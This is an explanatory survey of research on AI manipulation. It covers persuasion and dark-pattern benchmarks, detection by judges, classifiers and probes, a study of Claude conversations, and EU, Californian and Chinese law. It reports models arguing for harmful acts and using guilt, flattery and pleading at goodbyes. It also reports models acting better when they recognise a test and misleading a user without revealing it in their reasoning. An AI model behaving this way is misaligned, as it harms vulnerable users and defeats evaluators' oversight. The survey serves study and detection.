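MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 134 text adventure games. The player chooses an action from a list in each scene and earns points for reaching the game's goals. GPT-4 labelled the scenes in advance for conduct such as deception, manipulation and the pursuit of power, so the researchers could count an AI player's harmful actions as well as its points. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of labels at 2,861,610.

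Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. They could reduce it by steering the models, for example by instructing them to act morally, so that a model could behave more ethically and still score reasonably well.

The trade-off also depends on what the games' writers chose to reward. If a story awards points for blackmailing a duke, the highest-scoring player will blackmail him. Choosing "lie to the duke" from a menu also doesn't show that a model could write a convincing lie. The original results are for models from 2023 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

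### Single replies

DarkBench checks models' answers for dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. Kran and colleagues wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, then used language models to expand the set to 660. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three LLM judges labelled the answers.

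| Category | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation or advice on crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
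| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were designed to provoke such replies, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet them. Some of the categories also may not count as manipulation. A chatbot that gives a burglar advice hasn't manipulated the burglar, and a summary that changes the meaning of a text may just be a bad summary.

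Of the behaviors tested, user retention is the most closely related to loyalty and dependence. It appeared in 97% of Llama 3 70B's replies to the relevant prompts, and in 41% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kran and colleagues couldn't test them with companies' private system prompts, like the instructions to sell monitors that Owen's assistant had.

### Willingness to argue for harm

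The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model will try to talk someone into something seriously harmful. It uses 600 statements in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture. The system prompt tells the model to persuade a user of one statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is 20 or less out of 100. After each of three rounds, GPT-4o also judges whether the model's latest message was an attempt to persuade.

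APE counts any attempt to persuade, whether or not it would work and whether it is honest or manipulative. A model that argues sensibly for a harmless opinion gets the same mark as one that tries to make the user feel guilty. APE therefore measures willingness to persuade, and it is a test of safety only because some of the statements it asks models to argue for are very harmful.

All the models in the main comparison argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful ones, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts, so its safety training seems to have covered helping someone commit a crime but not persuading them to do it.

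*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Gemini's result depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before replying. It tried to persuade about 90% of the time on the low reasoning setting and about 25% of the time on the high one. The rates also rose and fell from one Gemini release to the next with no clear trend, so a good score for one version doesn't reliably predict how the next will do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

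*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tried a version of APE without the instruction to persuade, and the models it tested made no attempts to persuade on the plainly harmful topics. APE therefore mostly tests whether a model obeys a harmful instruction. It would provide little evidence about a model that had learned during training to manipulate people.

### How a model persuades once it agrees

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, a test that also examines a model's methods. It has 472 unethical tasks, such as running a financial scam, and 100 ethically neutral ones. The model talks to a simulated user for up to 15 turns. People check whether the model refused the task. If it didn't, an LLM judge looks for 15 unethical tactics and scores each as 0 (absent), 1 (unclear) or 2 (clearly present).

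Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at refusing unethical tasks, but it made unusually heavy use of unethical tactics in the tasks it accepted. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model was scored only on the tasks it accepted, and these differed between models. Still, a company that looked only at refusals would have missed the unethical tactics.

The researchers then told the persuading model about the user's weak points, such as a tendency to feel guilty. On neutral tasks, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. No one had told it to do anything unethical. All eight models are now old, but the finding matters for any assistant that remembers what its users confide.

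### Conversations with newer models

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 invented situations. In some, the user wanted comfort, and in others, advice about a purchase or a career. GPT-4o played the user, with a set personality and vulnerabilities, and the tested model had an objective that the user couldn't see. After four turns, GPT-4o scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, based on the model's written reasoning as well as its replies.

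Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 all averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so greater ability doesn't have to bring more manipulation. The totals are hard to interpret by themselves, because a model could reach 30 by using three strategies at full strength or all fifteen weakly. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never recorded a model flatly denying a fact.

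Four turns is a short conversation, and none of these tests comes close to Owen's year of nightly talks. Adding more turns may not help. When Kowal and colleagues ran APE for ten rounds, attempts to persuade became rarer as the two models drifted off the subject or began to flatter each other.

Test results also depend on the setting. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) warns that a test of one behaviour in one environment misses the most important differences. It also found that incentives stated in the prompt had no effect. Liu and colleagues had found that pressures such as time limits and penalties slightly raised GPT-4o's average tactics score on neutral tasks, from 0.24 to 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 2.

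### Nobody is there to manipulate

When GPT-4o plays a lonely man, it writes what it predicts such a man would say, but it has no loneliness for another model to exploit. In PersuSafety, an LLM judge rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness at 4.08 out of 5 when the simulated user was emotionally sensitive and 2.76 when the user was resilient. This difference is weak evidence about sensitive people, because the researchers had told the simulated users how to behave.

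CogManip shows how misleading tests with simulated users could be. The more manipulative the conversations were, the less the simulated users resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail was most closely linked to giving in. But among the real people in the DeepMind study, more manipulation didn't reliably go with more persuasion, and appeals to guilt went with less change of belief. GPT-4o, which played the users in CogManip, may have learned from novels and advice columns that emotional blackmail works, and responded accordingly. It was also the judge, and may have been more likely to rate a user as giving in after rating the conversation as highly manipulative. Yue and colleagues also calculated the correlation from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations do.

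The result can also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), models tried to persuade other models. In one environment, the estimated effect of Gemini 3.1 was 0.67 on Gemma 4-31B, 0.54 on GPT-5.4 Mini and almost exactly zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If all three had been used to simulate the same person, at least two of these estimates would have been wrong for that person.

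Simulated users also affect the model being tested. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro discuss policy with simulated users who had high or low expertise and high or low resistance. The table shows the share of Gemini's replies that contained a manipulative cue.

| Gemini's instructions | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
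| Help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The simulated conversations had more than twice as many replies with cues. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, though Gemini's harsher instructions may also have contributed. In both columns, however, the instruction to manipulate roughly tripled the rate. If that holds generally, simulated users are reasonable for comparing two prompts or model versions, but bad for estimating how much manipulation real users will encounter.

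They also made it possible to test the last row. The human experiments used only cards for comparison, not a helpful chatbot. The 1.9% suggests that Gemini seldom manipulates without a reason to.

### Can the judges be trusted?

Kowal and colleagues checked APE's judge against three researchers, who labelled a sample of messages by hand. The judge's labels matched the majority's 84% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, since a judge and a human who both label most messages "attempt" would often agree even if neither read them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.66. That implies chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. The actual agreement was 31 percentage points higher, which is 66% of the 47 points possible above chance.

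The human labels were least consistent for harmless facts, where it is hard to tell persuasion from explanation. Replacing the judge didn't change the main finding. When five models judged the same GPT-4o conversations, they found attempts to persuade on between 56% and 65% of the plainly harmful topics. With Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the user, the range was 57% to 74%.

Judge models are much worse at rating how hard a model is trying to persuade than at detecting whether it is trying at all. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a particular strength, then asked a judge to guess that strength on a 100-step scale. The judge did little better than chance and repeatedly gave certain numbers, such as 85, so the researchers used a yes-or-no judgement instead. This is a reason to be careful with CogManip's scores, because GPT-4o assigned them by grading each strategy on an eleven-step scale.

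A judge may also favour models from its own family. In DarkBench, Gemini found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did. As the DeepMind study showed, a judge can do well on clear examples of manipulation but badly on borderline ones.

### When a model knows it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in the blackmail simulations. APE's standard prompt makes the test obvious, since its opening describes a research study on persuasion.

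That sentence could raise or lower the score. One model might refuse because it expects somebody to read the transcript, while another might comply because a study sounds harmless. When the researchers removed the sentence, along with one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still argued for 75% of the plainly harmful acts. So the wording explains at most part of Gemini's result. This test doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would still score near zero in a setting that looked real.

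The forum post *cui bono chatgpt 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion* adapted APE to test whether GPT-4o would steer users away from the safer choice in AI research. Some prompts told the model that it was being evaluated, and others told it that it was in real use. More steering under the "real use" prompts would suggest that the model was hiding this behavior during evaluation. But a model may not believe the prompt, and telling it that a scenario is real could easily make the scenario look like a test.

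### What developers do with the results

Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The threshold, which King calls exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Automated tests can't show whether a model has reached this threshold, so the company also runs experiments with people.

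Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues think this is too reassuring. The odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5, though with so little data the difference could have been due to chance. They think it more likely that the new model was more persuasive. Even if they are wrong, the study could easily have missed a doubling, so it is weak evidence against one.

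OpenAI included persuasion among the four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, but stopped tracking it under the framework in April 2025. The company said that the framework was for severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave and its investigations of misuse, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. By this standard, if an assistant frightened a million lonely people into buying heart monitors, the harm would fall well short of severe.

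Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. The code is mainly concerned with attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, so the case of one man and his health app would matter only as part of a pattern. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines manipulation mostly by its harmful results. They argue for counting attempts too, because before a release a company can observe what its model does much more reliably than it can predict what will happen to users.

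Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests released with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an automated audit in which one model puts Claude through invented situations and another scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. These scores are useful for comparing Claude with its predecessors, but they can't be compared with Google's figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which include changes in real people's beliefs.

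## How can manipulation be detected in real conversations?

Tests before release can't show what a model does once millions of people are confiding in it. To find out, someone has to examine real conversations, starting with the text, and usually without knowing whether the model had a hidden goal.

### Classifiers and judges

An LLM judge or a trained classifier can label a conversation as manipulative or harmless. Researchers need examples that people have already labelled, either to train the classifier or to check the judge's labels.

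*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first collections of dialogues labelled for manipulation, built from 4,000 dialogues in film scripts. Seventeen students did the labelling, with three assigned to each dialogue. They decided whether one character was manipulating another and, if so, which of 11 techniques the character used and which of five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem or dependency, the character exploited. They agreed moderately on whether a dialogue was manipulative, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60.

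On dialogues where all three students had agreed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time. About 69% of these dialogues were manipulative, so a program that called every dialogue manipulative would have done slightly better. Training a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, on part of the collection raised its accuracy to 77%.

GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and Llama 2 13B, before this training, flagged 879 of them. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation. A detector that makes this mistake would be little use against Owen's assistant, which was never rude to him.

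GPT-4 Turbo was better at recognising dialogues that exploited dependency. It found 81% of them, and 64% of the dialogues it flagged for dependency had that label. It found 88% of the dialogues in which a character played the victim, but only 6% of its flags for this were right. These percentages rest on few examples, since only about a fifth of the dialogues had a label for vulnerability.

Those models are long out of date, and film characters don't talk like ordinary people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses reality television, where several people may be manipulating one another at once. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with hesitations and interruptions. Both cover conversations between people rather than with chatbots. Shen and colleagues list one collection of chatbot conversations, ChatbotManip, but a language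 model generated its 553 dialogues.

### How far people agree

If people disagree about which messages are manipulative, nobody can measure a detector's accuracy exactly. Agreement varies widely with the task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had two people label persuasion strategies. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) had two people label appeals to cognitive biases in comments that AI agents had posted covertly during a field experiment. *DECOR* (2026) had experts label a model's replies for deception.

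| What people labelled | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Deception in replies about the economy | 0.93 |
| Appeals to cognitive biases in comments | 0.84 |
| Persuasion strategies | 0.66 |
| Manipulation in film dialogues | 0.60 |
| Deception in replies about education | 0.55 |

Models can do this labelling about as well as people. GPT-5.1's agreement scores with the two people labelling persuasion strategies were 0.57 and 0.74. For the covert comments, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement scores with the two labellers were 0.90 and 0.92, though the researchers call their accuracy figures an upper bound because they used the same comments to improve their instructions.

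Two models can also agree and both be wrong. GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 had an agreement score of 0.82 on persuasion strategies, higher than the two people's. Models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's.

It is also hard to tell from the text of a conversation whether anyone was persuaded. Shen and colleagues found that labels for manipulative tactics were almost useless for predicting this. Asking models to predict directly how far each person's belief had moved worked better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. But a detector built that way would flag honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

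Some lies can't be detected from the text of a conversation alone. A judge reading Owen's conversation would need the company's price list to learn that the discount didn't end at midnight.

### Patterns that single messages don't show

No judge should call it manipulative if Martin's assistant remarks once that his sister often seems too busy for him, but twenty such remarks are a problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Research has a similar gap. *AI Watchdog* describes SHIELD, an earlier detector for companion chatbots, which its developers tested on invented single-turn conversations.

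A company could measure isolation from its own records. Suppose Martin mentions his sister 12 times in his first two months with the app, and the assistant encourages him to ring her six of those times. In the last two months he mentions her 15 times, and the assistant never encourages him to ring her. That change deserves a closer look. It may have a good explanation, such as Martin finding out that she was stealing from him, so a reviewer has to compare what the assistant said about her with what he said first.

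Escalation means that each reply confirms a bigger claim than the last. A man might begin by asking whether a colleague has been reading his emails, and twenty messages later the assistant is agreeing that the whole company has him under surveillance. Each reply may look like a small step from the one before, so a judge that sees only the latest exchange could pass them all. It would be more likely to detect the escalation if it compared the first claim with the last.

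Pressure at the moment of leaving is the easiest pattern to find, because people usually say when they are leaving. In their audit of companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues had to read only the replies to goodbyes. A company could likewise track the share of goodbyes in live conversations that get a plea or a hook. One clingy reply might suit a fictional character, but if the share jumped from 5% to 30% after an update, the company would know that something had changed.

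Detecting manipulation this way requires somebody to keep and analyse months of intimate conversation. Outside researchers rarely have such records, and many users wouldn't want the company to study them.

### Matched users

Another approach is to test whether a system treats vulnerable people differently. Researchers write two versions of a user that differ only in a vulnerability they disclose, then ask the system the same question in each role.

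For example, two users could ask whether to buy an extended warranty on a heart monitor. One mentions that he has been lonely since his wife died, and the other that he has been busy since his wife retired. An honest assistant should be kinder to the lonely man and might suggest a bereavement group. But his loneliness doesn't affect whether the warranty is worth the money, so both men should get the same advice about buying it.

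A model's replies vary by chance, so researchers would have to repeat the conversation many times. Suppose the assistant recommends the warranty in 64 of 200 conversations with the lonely man (32%) and 30 of 200 with the busy one (15%). The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 25, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing several wordings would help rule out a reaction to one odd phrase.

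A big advantage of this test is that people only have to decide whether a message recommended the warranty, not whether it was manipulative. The test is also well suited to detecting the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced in training, when their model behaved badly only with susceptible users.

Shen and colleagues used a fairly similar design with real people. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used their answers to a background questionnaire or to one that gave generic replies. But the questionnaire covered demographics, values and personality, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of a single vulnerability.

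A system that frightens everyone equally would pass a matched-user test. The test also works less well for someone like Owen, because his loneliness shows across a year of messages and a researcher couldn't change it by swapping one sentence. A company could change a detail in a real conversation and have the model regenerate the next reply, but an outsider without the system prompt and stored memories can only approximate this.

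### Looking inside the model

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing its next word. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. Researchers run labelled conversations through the model, record its activations at a particular point, and find the weights that best separate one label from another. In the simplest case, with two labels, the probe calculates

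probability of manipulation = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability about 82%. Real models have thousands of activations at each point, but the sum is still quick enough to do while the model is writing.

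*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes to track persuasion through a conversation, including the strategy used and the personality of the person being persuaded. For convenience, the researchers trained the probes on a different model from the one that wrote the dialogues. Their results therefore describe what happens inside a model as it reads persuasion, which may differ from what happens inside a model as it persuades.

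Even a probe on the right model is trained on labels from people or judges, so their disagreements affect what it flags. It may also detect something that merely accompanies manipulation, such as emotional language, and then flag an honest conversation about a death. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal workings, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, which can expose a lie that the reply conceals. If a model writes in its reasoning that the discount has no end date, then tells Owen it ends at midnight, a reader can spot the lie without checking the price list. In *DECOR*, experts labelled a model's reasoning separately from its replies. They agreed fairly well about the reasoning, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.89 depending on the subject.

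The absence of manipulative intent in a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. GPT-5.5 misled an investor without mentioning fraud in its reasoning, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained usually explained its harmful replies as good for the user. A model that has learned to flatter lonely people because they rate it highly may do so without any plan that could appear in its reasoning.

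### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest ones. That is far better than GPT-4 Turbo did on film dialogues. In 100,000 conversations, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong.

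| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. The other 999 are false alarms from 1% of the honest conversations. There are so many honest conversations that this 1% far outnumbers all the manipulative ones.

Catching every manipulative conversation would barely help, since it would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. Searching where manipulation is more common also helps. If 1 in 50 conversations on an app were manipulative, about 65% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

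A second check on the flagged conversations could improve the results further. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. But a second model may well wrongly flag the same honest conversations as the first.

While building their collection, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 film dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and found that only 464, about a third, were. Films contain a good deal of manipulation, and a smaller share of alerts would be correct in conversations where it is rarer. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, a detector with GPT-4 Turbo's error rates would be right in about one alert in 500.

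False alarms also distort estimates of how common manipulation is. In the table, the detector flags 1.1% of conversations, so counting every alert as a real case would make manipulation seem about eleven times as common as it is.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated detection to analyse about 1.5 million conversations between Claude and ordinary users from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which supplied the data.

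They weren't looking for manipulation as such. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or with actions they might regret. They called this disempowerment and divided it into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion** concerns facts. A user describes some ordinary symptoms, and Claude confirms that he has a rare disease.
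- **Value judgement distortion** concerns right and wrong. A user asks whether she is a good daughter and lets Claude decide.
- **Action distortion** concerns what people do. A user has Claude write the message that ends his relationship and sends it as it stands.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used a tool called Clio. A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on the three distortions and on four circumstances that might make harm more likely. It then wrote short descriptions of what had happened, software grouped the similar ones, and a model summarised each group. The researchers read these summaries instead of the conversations.

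| What Claude Opus 4.5 rated | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User is vulnerable | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| User is attached to Claude | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| User relies on Claude to function | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| User treats Claude as an authority | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

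The risk was higher in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion, as were about 5% of those on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

Conversations with more vulnerable, attached or reliant users were also more likely to get a high rating for distortion. That fits the idea that dependence makes people easier to mislead, but the same model assigned both sets of ratings. Signs of a user's distress may have made it more likely to give the conversation a high distortion rating.

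The severe rates are especially uncertain. Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's ratings against one person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A severe rate of 1 in 1,300 amounts to about 1,150 conversations. If Claude wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations it examined as severe, those errors could account for nearly all of them, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Many of the conversations wrongly rated severe would probably still have been moderate cases. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

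### Harm that users asked for

In the group summaries, Claude tells people who believe they are being stalked that their suspicions are "CONFIRMED", calls absent partners narcissists, and writes romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Reality distortion came most often from flattering agreement and rarely from outright invention. The problem escalated during the conversation in most of the groups involving reality distortion. It usually stayed level in those involving value judgements or actions, so a detector that looked only for escalation would miss many of them.

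Users had generally asked for the responses they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they gave up their own judgement and Claude went along with it.

That is a fair description of much of the evidence, but a model can impair a person's reasoning even when they asked for its opinion, for example if it keeps agreeing with a man who asks whether his neighbours are spying on him. The study measured the potential for harm and contains no evidence that Claude intended to manipulate anyone. None of its seven ratings covered guilt, false urgency or a hidden sales goal, so it can't show how common assistants like Owen's are.

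Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in a few conversations. About 0.05% contained evidence that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.02% that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages Claude had written, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

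To look for changes over time, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rise was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. They may also have rated fewer ordinary conversations as models made fewer plain mistakes, which would make the worrying ones a larger share of the sample. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

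### Why users' reports are a weak signal

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. Their ratings fell below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values, often because they already regretted what they had done, such as sending a text message. People who had adopted false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss someone who had become convinced that his family was plotting against him.

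People also miss manipulation when they have a button for reporting it. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 80% of the 150 participants flagged none of the manipulative replies. The typical participant flagged none even in the groups that had learned about such tricks beforehand. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies but followed the advice that came with them 77% of the time. Those who trusted AI more reported noticing less manipulation, so complaints may come mostly from the people least at risk.

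Noticing manipulation doesn't always protect people from it. The replies participants flagged most often, at 14%, were those in which the chatbot pretended to have human feelings or experiences, but participants still followed the advice in 73% of cases. Some reports of manipulation will also be wrong. For example, a man may feel manipulated when an honest assistant tells him he has had too much to drink.

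### Signs a person can check

Smith and colleagues designed their warning tool to highlight wording that pressures the user, name the tactic, and suggest a possible hidden incentive behind it. Without software, people can still ask which words are pressuring them and who gains if they comply. Several signs are worth checking, though each can have an innocent explanation.

- **The deadline comes from the seller**, not from the illness.
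- **The relationship comes up when the question is about something else**, such as whether to buy a heart monitor.
- **Other people keep coming off badly**, and the assistant never suggests talking to any of them.
- **Goodbyes don't end the conversation.** It is a bad sign if the chatbot regularly has one more thing to say.
- **The assistant always agrees, and the claims keep growing.** Comparing the first message with the latest one makes this easier to see.
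- **The assistant is certain about things it can't know**, such as what an absent husband is thinking or whether he will come back.
- **The advice changes when the personal details are gone.** This is a home version of the matched-user test. The person asks the same question in a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory switched off, and leaves out the fear or loneliness.

Owen could try this with his question about the heart monitor, keeping his age and symptoms, which should affect the answer, and leaving out that he talks to the assistant every night. He should ask more than once, since a chatbot may give different answers to the same question by chance.

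## What protects people?

Warning signs help Owen only if somebody acts on them. A law can force a company to stop, but American lawmakers have focused mostly on children and suicide rather than on lonely men with chest pain.

### The EU's two bans

The EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued the same month, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions,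 but the courts have final authority over what they mean.

Suppose Ruth, who has been lonely since her divorce, talks to a companion app every night. When she says goodnight, it tells her it will be alone in the dark until she comes back, and begs her to stay. She usually stays for another half-hour.

The technique is the easiest part to prove. The European Commission calls a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to, even if no human intended this. An app that learned to plead from its training data or its users' ratings can therefore break the law. It doesn't matter that Ruth can see what the app is doing, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. The company could argue that the pleading was incidental, but only if it had taken proper precautions, and the argument would be hard to believe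 if the app pleaded at a third of all goodbyes.

Distortion is harder to show. The plea must appreciably reduce Ruth's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made. The company would point out that a similar plea barely delayed strangers in the experiment with Jessie. Ruth stays much longer, but perhaps she wants to. To test this, investigators could compare the nights when the app pleads with the nights when it doesn't. They would normally consider the plea's effect on an average member of the group it targets, but the guidelines let them look at one person if the manipulation is tailored to her.

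The case would most likely fail because the harm would not count as significant. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how it builds up, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Half an hour of lost sleep is minor and reversible, although such effects can count for more if they happen often.

Ruth's case falls between two of the Commission's examples. In the first, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide, which is the kind of psychological harm the ban is meant to prevent. In the second, a companion seems human and keeps users engaged, but doesn't otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so the ban doesn't apply. Ruth would have to show that her app resembles the first, and there is little good evidence that chatbots cause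 dependence rather than attract people who are prone to it. The company could also blame her divorce, since the ban doesn't cover harm from outside causes that the company couldn't reasonably foresee.

Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help Ruth. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation, because anybody can be lonely, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). If she were fourteen, her age would bring her under 5(1)(b), and she wouldn't have to show that the app had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. She would still need to show significant harm, but the Commission sets a lower threshold for children.

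Anyone can complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under either ban seems to be public yet.

Consumer law would be more useful against Owen's assistant, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some sales tricks outright, including falsely claiming that an offer is about to end and telling customers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. Under data protection law, Italy's regulator fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025, partly for processing users' data without a proper legal basis.

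### California and China

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025 and a second, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), in September 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a person's social needs and keeping up a relationship. The new law keeps this definition. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general assistants, so it might cover Owen's.

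China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The table compares the parts of the three laws most relevant to manipulation.

| Law | Whom it mainly protects | Time limits and breaks | Dependence and flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (from January 2026) | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No specific rule |
| Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Children | One hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | Companies must take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and claims of special understanding |
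| China's measures (from July 2026) | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | Bans inducing dependence and using emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their interests |

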